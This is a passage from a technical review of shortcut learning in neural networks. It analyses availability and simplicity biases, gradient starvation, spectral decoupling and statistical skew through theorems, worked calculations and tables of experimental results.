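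The ninth derivative gives the direction of a bias but implies a tiny effect near the starting point. In the simplified model, changing either feature's scale by 10% lowers γ by less than one part in a trillion. The sign rule is consistent with the large biases in the experiments but does not explain their size. It gives limited support to the paper's claim that shortcut bias is inevitable in a ReLU network with one hidden layer.

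### Large clusters and fast learning

Lim and colleagues examine shortcuts whose advantage comes from the number of examples that contain them. They analyse a linear network on data that form Gaussian clusters, which could be the four groups in Waterbirds.

Suppose that a cluster holds a share π of the data, has its centre at μ, and has variance σ² in every direction. If the centres of all the clusters are at right angles to each other, each cluster has its own eigenfunction, with eigenvalue

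λ = σ² + π‖μ‖².

A larger cluster or a more distant centre gives a larger eigenvalue, so the network learns that direction faster. When training with squared error has converged, the weight along that direction is, apart from a minus sign for clusters labelled −1,

w = π‖μ‖/(σ² + π‖μ‖²).

With p = 0.95, each majority cluster has π = 0.475 and each minority cluster has π = 0.025. If all the centres are at distance 1 from the origin, the formulas give these values:

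| | σ² = 1 | σ² = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority eigenvalue | 1.475 | 0.485 |
| Minority eigenvalue | 1.025 | 0.035 |
| Minority error left when 1% of the majority error remains | 4% | 72% |
| Final majority weight | 0.322 | 0.979 |
| Final minority weight | 0.024 | 0.714 |

Higher variance narrows the gap in learning speed between majority and minority clusters but widens the gap in their final weights. With little variance, the network learns the majority clusters far sooner, but the minority weight largely catches up. With high variance, it learns both at similar speeds, but the minority weight ends up about 13 times smaller. A large eigenvalue therefore predicts which feature the network learns first better than it predicts how unequal the final weights will be.

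At σ² = 1, a new majority example gets the right label 76% of the time and a new minority example 52%, barely better than guessing. The clusters overlap heavily, so Lim and colleagues' assumption that the classes are nearly separable holds only loosely. They saw the same dependence on variance in a two-layer ReLU network trained on four clusters in a plane. Changing the cluster sizes tilted the decision boundary when the variance was large, but not when it was very small.

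Lim and colleagues caution that a more distant cluster centre raises the eigenvalue but can lower the weight w, so eigenvalues may misrepresent a feature's final influence. However, the output at the centre, w‖μ‖ = π‖μ‖²/(σ² + π‖μ‖²), always rises with distance.

Real groups share features, so their centres are not perpendicular. A waterbird on land shares its bird with waterbirds on water and its background with landbirds on land. A simple model of this overlap has a core feature and a shortcut, each +1 or −1. The core feature always equals the label, the shortcut equals it with probability p = 0.95, and both have independent noise of variance σ². The kernel's eigenfunctions are then the sum of the two features, with eigenvalue 1.9 + σ², and their difference, with eigenvalue 0.1 + σ². The sum is enough to classify the majority, but the network needs the difference to classify the minority,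 and it learns the difference more slowly because its eigenvalue is smaller. Noise also increases the network's reliance on the shortcut after convergence. The core and shortcut weights are 0.95 and 0.04 at σ² = 0.01, and 0.37 and 0.28 at σ² = 1.

### Are linear networks biased?

Hermann and colleagues found no availability bias in linear networks, while Lim and colleagues found that linear networks prefer shortcut features. The results are compatible because the two groups varied different things.

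Hermann and colleagues vary a feature's scale. If they multiply a feature by ten, a linear model trained to convergence with squared error can make the same predictions with that feature's weight divided by ten. Lim and colleagues instead vary the number of examples in each cluster, which changes how useful each direction is for predicting the label and therefore changes the best linear predictor.

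The papers also make different assumptions about variance. Hermann and colleagues' theorem lets it go to zero. Setting σ² = 0 in Lim and colleagues' formula gives every cluster a weight of 1/‖μ‖, whatever its size, so the preference for large clusters disappears. Lim and colleagues argue that real clusters are too spread out to safely assume small variance.

Hermann and colleagues subtract the optimal classifier's reliance on the shortcut from the network's, whereas Lim and colleagues report the network's weights directly. At convergence, these are the weights of the linear predictor with the lowest squared error on the training distribution, so the network has no excess reliance relative to that predictor. Its preference for the shortcut is statistically justified because the features are noisy.

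A linear model can still be sensitive to scale if it cannot fully adjust its weights. If training stops early, directions with large eigenvalues will have converged further than the others. A penalty on large weights, like the one in Bombari and Mondelli's analysis, also favours amplified features, because they need smaller weights. Puli and colleagues trained their classifier with cross-entropy loss. Neither paper's result for linear networks covers this loss, which also introduces the separate effect of margin maximization. Lim and colleagues show that a preference for large clusters can persist under a penalty that limits the margins.

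### Measuring availability on image datasets

For image data, Lim and colleagues measure how closely a proposed labelling g of the training images matches the top eigenvectors of a network's kernel K:

availability = gᵀKg/(‖g‖²‖K‖),

where ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared eigenvalues. If a kernel has eigenvalues of 10 and 1, a labelling along the first eigenvector has an availability of 0.995, and one along the second has 0.0995. They compute K from the network itself, using 500 training images, and can repeat this at any point in training.

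They also measure "predictability", which they define as the average product of the shortcut label and the true label. This would be 0.90 for a shortcut that agrees with the true label in 95% of cases. But the values they report match the share of cases in which the labels agree, which is the same as predictivity. The table gives these values and the shortcut label's availability minus the true label's, after 1,000 training steps with cross-entropy loss. Patched-MNIST marks most digits of one class with a small patch in the corner.

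| Dataset | Network | Shortcut label's predictivity | Availability gap over five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Pretrained ResNet-18 | 0.987 | 0.015 ± 0.045 |
| CelebA | Pretrained ResNet-18 | 0.991 | 0.020 ± 0.016 |
| Colored-MNIST | Two-layer ReLU network | 0.950 | 0.098 ± 0.013 |
| Patched-MNIST | Two-layer ReLU network | 0.950 | 0.016 ± 0.006 |

The shortcut label has higher average availability than the intended label on all four datasets, as the theory predicts. The evidence is clearest for Colored-MNIST. On Waterbirds, the reported spread is three times the difference between the two labels, although with squared error the difference was 0.018 ± 0.008.

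The Waterbirds and CelebA figures are harder to interpret because Lim and colleagues based the shortcut labels on a trained network's predictions, not simply on "water background" or "woman". They gave every image in a group the class the network predicted most often for that group. The network recognized 47% of the waterbirds on land, so the shortcut label counts all of them as landbirds. The network's test predictions matched this label about 83% of the time and the true label about 82%. Since Lim and colleagues chose the label to fit the predictions, this small difference is weak evidence that the shortcut dominates.

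Class imbalance may also contribute to the gap. Counting waterbirds on land as landbirds brings the label closer to "always landbird", which is easy to learn because most training birds are landbirds. In another experiment, Lim and colleagues shrank the birds by 40% and trained a ResNet-18 from random weights. The network first classified every bird as a landbird. Its final predictions were closer to the plain background label than to the true label, even though the background label had lower availability throughout, so availability did not predict which feature the network came to rely on.

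The results for simpler manipulations fit the theory better. Enlarging the patch in Patched-MNIST from one pixel to seven by seven pixels raised the shortcut's availability. Strengthening the correlation between a shortcut and the label also raised the shortcut's availability, so this measure separates availability from predictivity less cleanly than amplification does.

Availability also depends on the network's starting weights. In one set of cat and dog photographs, 95% of the cats and 5% of the dogs were dark, so color was a shortcut for telling the species apart. For a ResNet-18 with random initial weights, color was more available than species, and the network relied on it. For a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, which includes cats and dogs, species was more available, and the network's predictions followed it more closely.

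## Simplicity bias: why the easier decision rule wins

Features also differ in how complicated a rule it takes to turn them into a label. One threshold on average brightness separates dark animals from light ones, but no brightness threshold separates cats from dogs. Simplicity bias is the tendency of trained networks to use the feature that needs the simplest decision rule. Many explanations of shortcut learning rely on it, but their measures of simplicity differ.

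### Competing definitions of a simple feature

Shah and colleagues measure a feature's simplicity by the number of linear pieces in the decision boundary. A feature whose classes can be separated by a single threshold needs one piece, and a feature whose classes alternate along a line needs several. For features made of bits, theorists often use the degree, which is the number of bits in the largest product when the feature is written as a polynomial. Others use frequency, or how rapidly the label changes as the input changes. Hermann and Lampinen measure how accurately a linear classifier can decode the feature from an untrained network. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, count the input directions that affect a network's output.

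These definitions can rank the same two features differently. Suppose each bit is +1 or −1. One feature is the majority vote of three bits, which equals (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃)/2. The other is the XOR of two bits (whether they differ), which equals −x₁x₂.

| Measure | Majority of three | XOR of two | Simpler feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pieces | 1 | 2 | Majority |
| Degree | 3 | 2 | XOR |
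| Average frequency (mean degree of the terms, weighted by squared coefficients) | 1.5 | 2 | Majority |
| Best linear accuracy on the raw bits | 100% | 75% | Majority |
| Input directions needed | 1 | 1 | Tie |

XOR needs only one direction, x₁ + x₂. This sum is 0 when the bits differ and ±2 when they match, so two thresholds on it separate the two cases.

Paren notes that researchers have no agreed definition of simplicity, but expects the various measures to correlate strongly except on carefully constructed functions. Most of the evidence for simplicity bias comes from such functions. In natural images, it is hard to count the linear pieces that a bird or a background requires, but frequency is easier to measure. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) found that in texture-driven tasks, networks learned from either a few low-frequency components or many high-frequency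 ones.

### A theorem about one linear and one slab feature

Shah and colleagues built datasets from coordinates that predict the label equally well but require decision boundaries of different complexity. In a linear coordinate, positive examples lie between 0.1 and 1 and negative examples between −1 and −0.1. In a k-slab coordinate, the two classes alternate across k intervals, so a classifier needs k − 1 thresholds to separate them.

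Their theorem uses a simplified version with one linear coordinate, one 3-slab coordinate and d − 2 coordinates of Gaussian noise. The linear coordinate equals the label y. The slab coordinate is 0 for negative examples and randomly +1 or −1 for positive ones. The network has k hidden ReLU units:

f(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ·ReLU(wⱼ·x).

The output weights vⱼ stay fixed at ±1/√k, and gradient descent trains only the first-layer weights wⱼ. The loss is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·f(x)), which reaches zero once an example's margin is 1.

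After about 4/η steps, where η is the learning rate, the test error is close to zero. Each unit's weight on the linear coordinate has grown to about 2/√k, while its weight on the slab coordinate has barely changed. The linear weight is now roughly √d times the slab weight.

The slab weight hardly moves because its gradients cancel. While every margin is below 1, each example that activates a hidden unit pushes that unit's weights in proportion to y·x. For the linear coordinate, y·x₁ is always 1, so the pushes add up to an average of about ½ (in units of ηvⱼ). For the slab coordinate, negative examples contribute nothing, and positive examples contribute +1 and −1 equally often. The average push is

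¼[Φ((w₁ + w₂)/‖w̄‖) − Φ((w₁ − w₂)/‖w̄‖)],

where w₁ and w₂ are the unit's linear and slab weights and ‖w̄‖ is the length of its noise weights. With 10,000 coordinates, w₂ typically starts at about 0.01 times ‖w̄‖. The slab's push is then about 0.002, or 250 times weaker than the linear one. It weakens further as w₁ grows, because the unit becomes active on nearly all positive examples or nearly none, and in both cases the two outer slabs cancel.

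The theorem covers only the start of training, until the hinge loss is almost zero. Cross-entropy keeps producing small gradients after that, and the theorem does not show how they would change the network. The small initial weights keep the untrained network's output near zero, so every example contributes to the gradient at first. They also let the linear weight quickly outgrow the random ones.

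The network also has no bias terms, so if only its slab weights were nonzero, it would output 0 for every negative example and could not classify by the slab coordinate alone. The explicit constants in the proof require more than e⁸⁰⁰ input coordinates. The theorem therefore identifies a mechanism, but only experiments can show whether it matters in networks of ordinary size.

### Experiments with slabs and stacked images

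Shah and colleagues' main experiments used 50 coordinates, randomly rotated so that no single input value contained a feature. When one coordinate was linear and the other 49 had 5 slabs, fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all relied only on the linear one. Shuffling all 49 slab coordinates between examples left the outputs almost unchanged, while shuffling the linear coordinate reduced performance to chance. Networks also relied on a single 5-slab coordinate over 49 coordinates with 7 slabs, so the feature they use doesn't have to be linear, just simpler than the others.

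A network with 2,000 hidden units still relied on one linear coordinate when there were 249 slab coordinates. Without the linear coordinate, networks trained on the same number of examples reached 100% accuracy using the slabs, so they had enough data and capacity to learn them.

Shah and colleagues tried three optimizers, four activation functions, dropout, and initial weights from a tenth to ten times the usual size. None of these changed the result. However, a network already trained on 7-slab features kept using the slabs after further training on data with a linear coordinate, though it also relied on that coordinate. A network whose initial weights were halfway between those pretrained weights and random ones switched entirely to the linear coordinate.

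On MNIST-CIFAR, all four convolutional networks tested followed the digit and ignored the photograph, and the result held for three different choices of classes. This is weaker evidence about simplicity because the digit was also more predictive in practice. GoogLeNet reached only 95.4% accuracy when given the photographs alone. Handwritten digits also have higher contrast than most photographs.

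Networks may retain some information about the photograph. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that networks generally respond to it when the analysis keeps only their top-ranked spectral components. This can be consistent with the result from Shah and colleagues, who measured the output of the whole network. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) argues that simple features grow faster and dominate the others. In its experiments, a classifier fitted to the last layer could use the other features only with weights about 50 times larger than those of a regularized classifier.

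*Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2022) proposes that the last layer contains many copies of the simple feature. Suppose nine of the layer's ten values copy the digit, one copies the photograph, and all ten equal the label in the training data. The max-margin classifier gives all ten the same weight, so the digit gets 90% of the total and determines the answer whenever the digit and photograph disagree.

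In another experiment, Shah and colleagues made the simple feature less predictive than the complex ones. They placed 10% of the examples in a band where the linear coordinate is unrelated to the label, so that coordinate alone can give at most 95% accuracy. Each of the 7-slab coordinates, 49 in all, still predicted the label perfectly. They trained six fully connected networks and chose the best of 180 training settings for each. Test accuracy was between 94.0% and 94.9%, and shuffling the linear coordinate reduced it to 50%. Combining several networks didn't help in a noisier version of this task, because they all relied on the same feature and made the same mistakes.

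### Decodability before training

The easiest feature to decode from an untrained network may be the one that training favours. Hermann and Lampinen tested this on images that each showed one of ten shapes in one of ten colours and one of ten textures. In untrained versions of AlexNet (an older convolutional network) and ResNet-50, colour was easiest to decode, followed by shape and then texture.

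They then trained networks on data in which two of the features predicted the label perfectly. After training, colour was easier to decode than shape, and shape was easier than texture, the same order as before training. The less decodable feature sometimes became harder to decode than in the untrained network, even though it predicted every label. These results concern what the networks represented, and their outputs may not have followed the same order. The ranking covers only three features, so it is limited evidence for a general rule.

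Their experiment with bit strings directly measured how much a network used each feature, by making one feature uninformative at test time. A five-layer network relied more on an easy feature with a predictivity of 0.8 than on a hard one, an XOR, with a predictivity of 0.9. If the features' errors were independent, the best classifier would give the hard feature a weight of 2.20 and the easy one 1.39, by the log-odds formula, so it would follow the hard feature whenever the two disagreed. However, the network was trained on only 256 examples, which may have made the hard feature difficult to learn at all.

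The image experiments gave a different result when only one feature perfectly predicted the label. Training always made that feature easier to decode, unless it was already fully decodable. A second feature that was only correlated with it generally stayed as decodable as before or became harder to decode, except at a correlation of 0.9, where it became slightly easier.

### A definition that needs no hand-made features

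Morwani and colleagues define simplicity bias by looking for a small set of directions in the input space that meets two conditions, so they don't need to decide first which features an input contains. Replacing everything outside those directions with values from another example should leave the network's output nearly unchanged, and a new network trained only on what lies outside them should still be accurate. The first condition alone would be uninformative, because any two-class linear classifier meets it with a single direction. The second shows that the network ignored useful information outside the directions it relied on.

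Their main theorem applies to networks with one infinitely wide hidden layer, trained with cross-entropy. The input coordinates must be independent of each other given the label. Exactly one must be linearly separable, and at least one other must be able to classify the data perfectly with a nonlinear boundary. If training converges and certain technical conditions hold, the final network depends only on the linear coordinate. Unlike Shah and colleagues' theorem, this one covers the end of training, and it applies to a much broader family of data.

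The initial weights must be in the "rich" regime, where the first layer changes substantially during training. For the NTK regime, where that layer barely changes, Morwani and colleagues prove a similar result on one dataset. In that dataset, the linear coordinate is at least seven times as large as each of the others, so it also has an advantage in scale. Neither theorem covers deeper networks, because it is not known which solution gradient descent converges to in them.

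They tested the definition on real images by training a network with 100 hidden units on the 2,048 output features of a frozen, pretrained ResNet-50. Imagenette is an easy ten-class subset of ImageNet, and its binary version has two of those classes. The table gives percent accuracies for the rich regime.

| Dataset | Directions kept | Ordinary accuracy | Other directions swapped | Kept directions swapped | New network without the kept directions |
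|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary Imagenette | 1 | 93.1 | 89.9 | 49.5 | 91.4 |
| Imagenette | 10 | 79.5 | 75.9 | 9.3 | 71.9 |
| Waterbirds | 3 | 91.9 | 91.5 | 62.5 | 89.9 |
| MNIST-CIFAR | 1 | 99.7 | 94.2 | 55.2 | 99.0 |

On Waterbirds, three of the 2,048 directions almost completely determined the predicted class, but a new network did nearly as well without them. Swapping the other directions still changed the original networks' raw output scores by 25% to 39%.

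This is good evidence that small networks leave useful information unused, but not that they tend to learn shortcuts instead of the intended features. Morwani and colleagues did not test whether the three Waterbirds directions represented the bird or the background, and they reported average accuracy rather than worst-group accuracy. Even the best linear classifier can leave useful information unused in other directions if some features are noisier than others.

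The bias may be less extreme in full-size networks trained on natural images. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes a study of ResNets trained on ImageNet. Simpler features tended to appear earlier and to matter more to the networks' decisions, but complex features still contributed.

### When the data cannot correct the network

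The simple feature predicts every training label in both theorems, MNIST-CIFAR, the noiseless slab datasets and the images with two perfect features. No training example contradicts the simple rule, so a network that uses it can reach near-zero loss without learning anything else. Waterbirds, with p = 0.95, has about 240 training images in which the background predicts the wrong label. Complete reliance on a perfect feature does not imply that a network would ignore such exceptions.

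In *One-Pixel Shortcut*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) changed one pixel in every CIFAR-10 training image, using the same position and colour for all images of a class. A ResNet-18 trained on these images scored 15.56% on unaltered test images, compared with 94.01% after ordinary training. When they combined the altered pixels with randomly chosen images, the network predicted the pixel's class 72% of the time. The pixel covers about a thousandth of the image, so its area cannot explain this preference. But the pixel matched the label in every training image, so the experiment doesn't show how the network would handle exceptions.

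The number of exceptions is central to a theory from Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*. They treat a network as choosing the rule that gives the shortest total description of the training labels:

total cost = L + N·D.

L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of training examples, and D is the average number of extra bits per example needed to correct the rule's predictions. A simple shortcut has a small L, but a more accurate core feature has a smaller D, so the core feature wins once N is large enough.

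Suppose that the core feature is perfect but takes 10,000 more bits to describe than the shortcut. At p = 0.95, the shortcut requires 0.286 extra bits per example, so the core feature becomes the better choice at about 35,000 examples. At p = 0.99, this happens at about 124,000 examples, and at p = 1 it never happens. The formula also predicts that still more data can make a network less robust if an even more complex shortcut improves accuracy further. On a version of Colored-MNIST with an added watermark, networks switched features in the order the theory predicts.

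Shah and colleagues' experiment with a noisy linear coordinate is harder for this theory to explain. The best linear rule misclassifies about 2,000 of their 40,000 training examples, so the simple feature did not fit all the data. The networks reached training accuracies of 98.4% to 99.9%, mostly by memorizing these exceptions, and still made no use of the slabs. Correcting the linear rule takes about 4,000 bits in total, while a 7-slab rule takes far fewer because it needs only five more thresholds. An ideal compressor would therefore use a slab feature. Marty and colleagues allow L to depend on the learning algorithm, so their theory can fit the result if slab rules are hard for gradient descent to learn, but it does not explain why they would be.

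## Which feature the first gradients favour, and how it starves the other

How hard a rule is for gradient descent to learn depends partly on the gradients at the start of training. Before a network has learned anything, every margin is close to 0, so every training example has the same influence on the first step. In a linear model, a short calculation then gives how far each feature's weight moves.

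### The first step in a linear model

Suppose each input consists of two numbers, a core feature β_c·y and a shortcut feature β_s·s. Here y is the label, s is +1 or −1 and agrees with y with probability p, and the constants β_c and β_s are the features' scales. The model's score is w_c·β_c·y + w_s·β_s·s, and the weights w_c and w_s start at 0.

With cross-entropy loss and every margin at 0, each example pushes the weights by ½·y·x, where x is the input. Averaging over the data, a first step with learning rate η changes the weights by

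Δw_c = ½η·β_c and Δw_s = ½η·β_s(2p − 1).

The factor 2p − 1 appears because the majority group pushes the shortcut's weight up with a total force of p and the minority group pushes it down with a force of 1 − p. The shortcut's weight therefore takes the lead when

β_s(2p − 1) > β_c.

For the first gradients to favour the shortcut at p = 0.95, its scale needs to be only 11% larger than the core feature's. At p = 0.6, it needs to be more than five times as large, and at p = 0.5 the two pushes cancel at any scale.

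The model multiplies each feature by its weight to get the score, so a feature's scale counts twice, first in the weight's update and again in the score. After the first step, the core feature contributes to the score in proportion to β_c² and the shortcut in proportion to β_s²(2p − 1). The shortcut therefore dominates the score at a lower ratio of scales than it needs to get the larger weight, about 1.05 at p = 0.95 and 2.24 at p = 0.6. In Puli and colleagues' data, where p is 0.9 and the shortcut is ten times as large as the core feature, the shortcut's weight moves 8 times as far in the first step and the shortcut contributes 80 times as much to the score.

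### The same condition in a wide network

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (Fazla and Hashemi, 2026) proves a version of this condition for wide networks in the NTK regime. In the theorem, β_c and β_s are the strengths of the two features in the kernel, which are the squares of the scales in the linear model above.

Averaged over random initial weights, a majority example's margin initially changes at a rate of ½[β_c + β_s(2p − 1)] and a minority example's at ½[β_c − β_s(2p − 1)]. If the shortcut's kernel strength β_s is 2, the core feature's β_c is 1 and p = 0.95, these rates are 1.4 and −0.4. The network therefore misclassifies minority examples at first, and their loss rises above its starting value of ln 2 (about 0.69).

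The theorem does not establish how long this lasts. Fazla and Hashemi also approximate how the rates change, and in this example the minority's decline begins to slow immediately, because the majority examples lose influence as their margins grow and the minority examples gain it.

The proof assumes that the network adds the outputs of two separate subnetworks, one for each feature, and that each subnetwork's kernel contains a single pattern, either the label or the shortcut. A more general version gives every example its own feature strengths. The loss on a minority example with a clear core feature and a faint shortcut can then fall from the start, even while the loss on other minority examples rises.

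Fazla and Hashemi tested the threshold on the two-number linear model. They varied p and the ratio of the scales, and recorded the peak loss on minority examples. They report a consistent change in behaviour where β_s(2p − 1) = β_c. However, β in this test is the feature's scale, not its kernel strength, so the minority loss should begin to rise where β_s²(2p − 1) = β_c². The two thresholds nearly coincide at p = 0.95 but differ by more than a factor of two at p = 0.6. The test is therefore better evidence for the trade-off between scale and correlation than for the exact threshold.

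They also trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and tracked its average scores for landbirds on land, using the full images, the birds alone and the backgrounds alone. The scores for backgrounds alone settled much sooner than those for birds alone. This agrees with the theorem, but they did not measure the two kernel strengths, so the experiment does not test the threshold in a real network.

### How a common feature starves a rare one

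An early lead matters because it keeps the other feature from catching up at its own pace. Once the network can classify an example confidently from the leading feature, that example has almost no influence on training, so the other features in it lose their signal too. Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) named this effect gradient starvation in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*.

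They considered a class in which every example contains one feature and only a fraction q also contains a second. Neither feature occurs in the other class, so the second feature identifies the class perfectly whenever it appears. Training stops when the network assigns every example of the class a probability of at least 1 − δ. The theorem limits the network's confidence on a new input that contains only the rare feature:

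confidence ≤ 1/(1 + e^(−qL)), where L = ln((1 − δ)/δ).

If a tenth of the examples contain the rare feature and training stops at 99.99% confidence, the network's confidence on the rare feature alone is at most 72%. If training stops at 99%, the limit is 61%.

The proof compares how fast the network's scores for the two features grow. Examples with both features raise both scores equally, and the remaining examples raise only the common feature's score. The network is also more confident about the examples with both features, so they raise the scores less. The rare feature's score therefore never exceeds q times the common feature's.

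Part of this gap comes from the rare feature's frequency rather than from starvation, because a feature that occurs a tenth as often would get a tenth of the gradient even if examples never lost influence. But if the rare feature appeared on its own in that tenth of the data, its examples would keep contributing to the gradient until the network classified them confidently. In a simplified calculation with the output weight fixed at 1, the network would be about 99.9% confident in the rare feature by the time it was 99.99% confident in the common one. Most of the shortfall in the theorem therefore comes from the two features sharing examples.

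The theorem applies to a network with one hidden layer and requires strong assumptions. Inputs from the same class must have positive dot products with each other, inputs from different classes must not, and each hidden unit must initially respond to only one class. As a result, the two classes never interfere with each other during training.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues brightened every dog photograph in a cats-and-dogs dataset and darkened every cat photograph. A network trained on these images scored 100% on test images altered the same way and 43.2% on unaltered ones. They attribute the gap to starvation, since the brightness cue appears in every image and whiskers or outlines appear in fewer. But classifying by brightness also takes a simpler rule, and brightness predicts every training label, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of frequency.

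### A definition based on feature strength

*Gradient Starvation* (2020) begins with two curved classes of points in a plane. A two-layer network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line could separate the classes, the network used almost only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary passed very close to the data. Longer training, weight decay, dropout, batch normalization and a different optimizer did not restore the curved boundary.

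The formal definition uses the NTK regime, where the network's outputs are a linear function of its parameters θ. Let Φ be the matrix of derivatives of each training output with respect to each parameter, and let Y be the diagonal matrix of labels. The singular value decomposition

YΦ = U·S·Vᵀ

gives a set of perpendicular directions in parameter space, the columns of V. The definition treats each direction as a feature. The singular value s_j is the strength of feature j, and U_ij is the amount of it in example i. The network's response to the feature is z_j = Σᵢ U_ij·mᵢ, where mᵢ is the example's margin.

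Let z_j* be the response after training has reached the minimum of cross-entropy loss plus weight decay, ½λ‖θ‖². Feature i starves feature j if

dz_j*/d(sᵢ²) < 0,

so that strengthening feature i reduces the network's final response to feature j.

The main theorem covers two features with a small overlap δ:

U = [√(1 − δ²), −δ; δ, √(1 − δ²)].

Here the first example consists mostly of feature 1 and the second mostly of feature 2. If feature 1 is stronger, it starves feature 2 by helping to classify the second example, which then produces less gradient for learning feature 2.

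The size of the effect depends on the difference in strength. Take δ = 0.1 and s₂²/λ = 10. Solving the equations for the minimum numerically gives these values:

| Strength of feature 1, s₁²/λ | Response to feature 2 |
|---|---|
| 20 | 1.46 |
| 100 | 1.41 |
| 1,000 | 1.06 |

Feature 2 is equally strong in all three rows. Even when feature 1 is 100 times as strong by this measure, the network still responds to feature 2.

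Besides the NTK regime, the theorem assumes two classes and only two interacting features, and its proof approximates the solution for small overlaps and confident predictions. It compares the end points of training, so it does not show how long the weaker feature takes to appear. The features are directions determined by the kernel, and one direction might combine parts of a bird with parts of its background. The theorem therefore does not directly establish that a background feature starves a bird feature.

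### Why a penalty on the outputs removes the coupling

*Gradient Starvation* proposes to replace weight decay with a penalty on the network's raw outputs, or logits:

loss = Σᵢ ln(1 + e^(−mᵢ)) + ½λ·Σᵢ ŷᵢ².

The method is called spectral decoupling. The smallest parameters that produce responses z₁, z₂ and so on have a squared norm of Σⱼ zⱼ²/sⱼ², so weight decay penalises a response to a strong feature less than an equal response to a weak one. The new penalty equals Σⱼ zⱼ², which penalises equal responses equally, however strong the feature.

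The labels are ±1, so ŷᵢ² = mᵢ², and the loss becomes a sum of separate terms, one for each example:

Σᵢ [ln(1 + e^(−mᵢ)) + ½λmᵢ²].

If the network has enough parameters to set every margin independently, the best margin m for one example no longer depends on the others. It solves 1/(1 + e^m) = λm, which gives m ≈ 3.4 for every example when λ = 0.01.

The paper derives this through a variable αᵢ for each example, which equals 1/(1 + e^(mᵢ)) at the minimum. Under weight decay, the training equation for each αᵢ contains all the others through the matrix U·S²·Uᵀ:

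dα/dt = η[ln((1 − α)/α) − U·S²·Uᵀ·α/λ].

Under the output penalty, S⁻² cancels S². Since U·Uᵀ is the identity matrix, the last term becomes α/λ, and each example follows its own equation.

In the two-number linear model, the majority margin is w_cβ_c + w_sβ_s and the minority margin is w_cβ_c − w_sβ_s. Both can equal the target margin of 3.4 only if the shortcut's weight is zero, so spectral decoupling removes the shortcut completely, however few minority examples there are. At p = 1 there are no minority examples, and the shortcut alone can give every example its target margin. The method therefore needs some minority examples to work, at least in this model.

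### What spectral decoupling changed in practice

The experiments used networks outside the theory's assumptions, including convolutional networks of ordinary width. The table gives accuracies in percent.

| Dataset | Test condition | Standard training | Spectral decoupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Images altered slightly to cause errors | 30.1 | 67.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | Images altered slightly to cause errors | 14.3 | 24.9 |
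| Colored-MNIST | Colour agrees with the label 10% of the time | 23.7 | 68.4 |
| CelebA | Worst group | 40.4 | 83.2 |

Accuracy on unaltered CIFAR images did not fall. These two results suggest that the networks' decision boundaries moved further from the data, but the test involves no known shortcut.

On Colored-MNIST test images that contained only colour and no digit, the networks trained with and without spectral decoupling both scored 9.4%, so both had learned colour. Spectral decoupling made the network less confident in its predictions from colour. The entropy of the predictions, which is zero when a network is completely certain, was 0.41 with spectral decoupling and 0.00 without it. Digit shape could therefore outweigh colour when both features were present.

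This was the original Colored-MNIST, where colour is the better predictor in training. Training accuracy fell from 91.1% to 70.0%, whereas following colour would give about 85%. Spectral decoupling therefore moved the network away from the best predictor for the training data, which is more than removing excess reliance on the shortcut. The experiment also used the test distribution to choose the strength of the penalty, which would be impossible if the shift were unknown.

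The CelebA result needed a modified penalty, ½λ(ŷ − γ)², with separate values of λ and γ for blond and dark hair, which makes four settings to tune. Different targets for the two classes can also compensate for the small number of blond people in the data, so the improvement may not come entirely from decoupling the features. Average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%.

### Statistical skew

Without a penalty, the early push towards the shortcut fades very slowly. Nagarajan and colleagues call the cause statistical skew, the bias that unequal group sizes create in gradient descent when training stops after a finite time. They isolate it in a dataset with four distinct points, where both features are +1 or −1. The core feature equals the label, and the shortcut agrees with the label with probability p. The max-margin classifier for these points ignores the shortcut, whatever p is.

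They replace cross-entropy with the exponential loss e^(−m), which behaves similarly once margins are large and allows an exact solution. The average loss is

p·e^(−(w_c + w_s)) + (1 − p)·e^(−(w_c − w_s)).

The majority margin w_c + w_s and the minority margin w_c − w_s now follow separate equations. If the weights start at 0 and the learning rate is very small, then after training time t (the number of steps times the learning rate)

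w_c + w_s = ln(1 + 2pt) and w_c − w_s = ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t).

The shortcut's weight is half the difference between these margins. It approaches ½·ln(p/(1 − p)), which is half the shortcut's log-odds of being right. The core weight is half the sum of the margins and grows without limit. At p = 0.9, the shortcut's weight settles at ½·ln 9 ≈ 1.10, while the core weight grows like ln(0.6t).

| Training time t | Core weight | Shortcut weight | Shortcut weight divided by core weight |
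|---|---|---|---|
| Just above 0 | Near 0 | Near 0 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| 1,000 | 6.40 | 1.10 | 0.17 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.30 | 1.10 | 0.08 |

The first ratio is 2p − 1, as in the first gradient step. Halving the ratio from 0.17 to 0.08 takes a thousand times as much training. The shortcut's weight never shrinks during this time. At t = 1,000, each minority example produces about nine times as much gradient as each majority example, but there are nine times as many majority examples, so the two groups' gradients on the shortcut's weight almost cancel.

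The solution also shows how much the shortcut reduces the core feature's weight. Without a shortcut, the core weight would be ln(1 + t), or 6.91 at t = 1,000. With a shortcut at p = 0.9, it is 6.40. At p = 1, the two features contribute equally and the core weight is only 3.80. In this model, even a few examples that break the shortcut eventually provide a training signal for the core feature that the shortcut cannot eliminate.

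Statistical skew causes no errors on these four points, because the core weight is always larger. The model can misclassify points if the shortcut is larger at test time than in training. At t = 1,000, a shortcut that points to the wrong class changes the prediction once it is about six times its training value. At t = 1,000,000, it must be about twelve times its training value.

Nagarajan and colleagues prove a similar result for core features with many dimensions. If r is the shortcut's contribution to the score divided by the core feature's, then for large t

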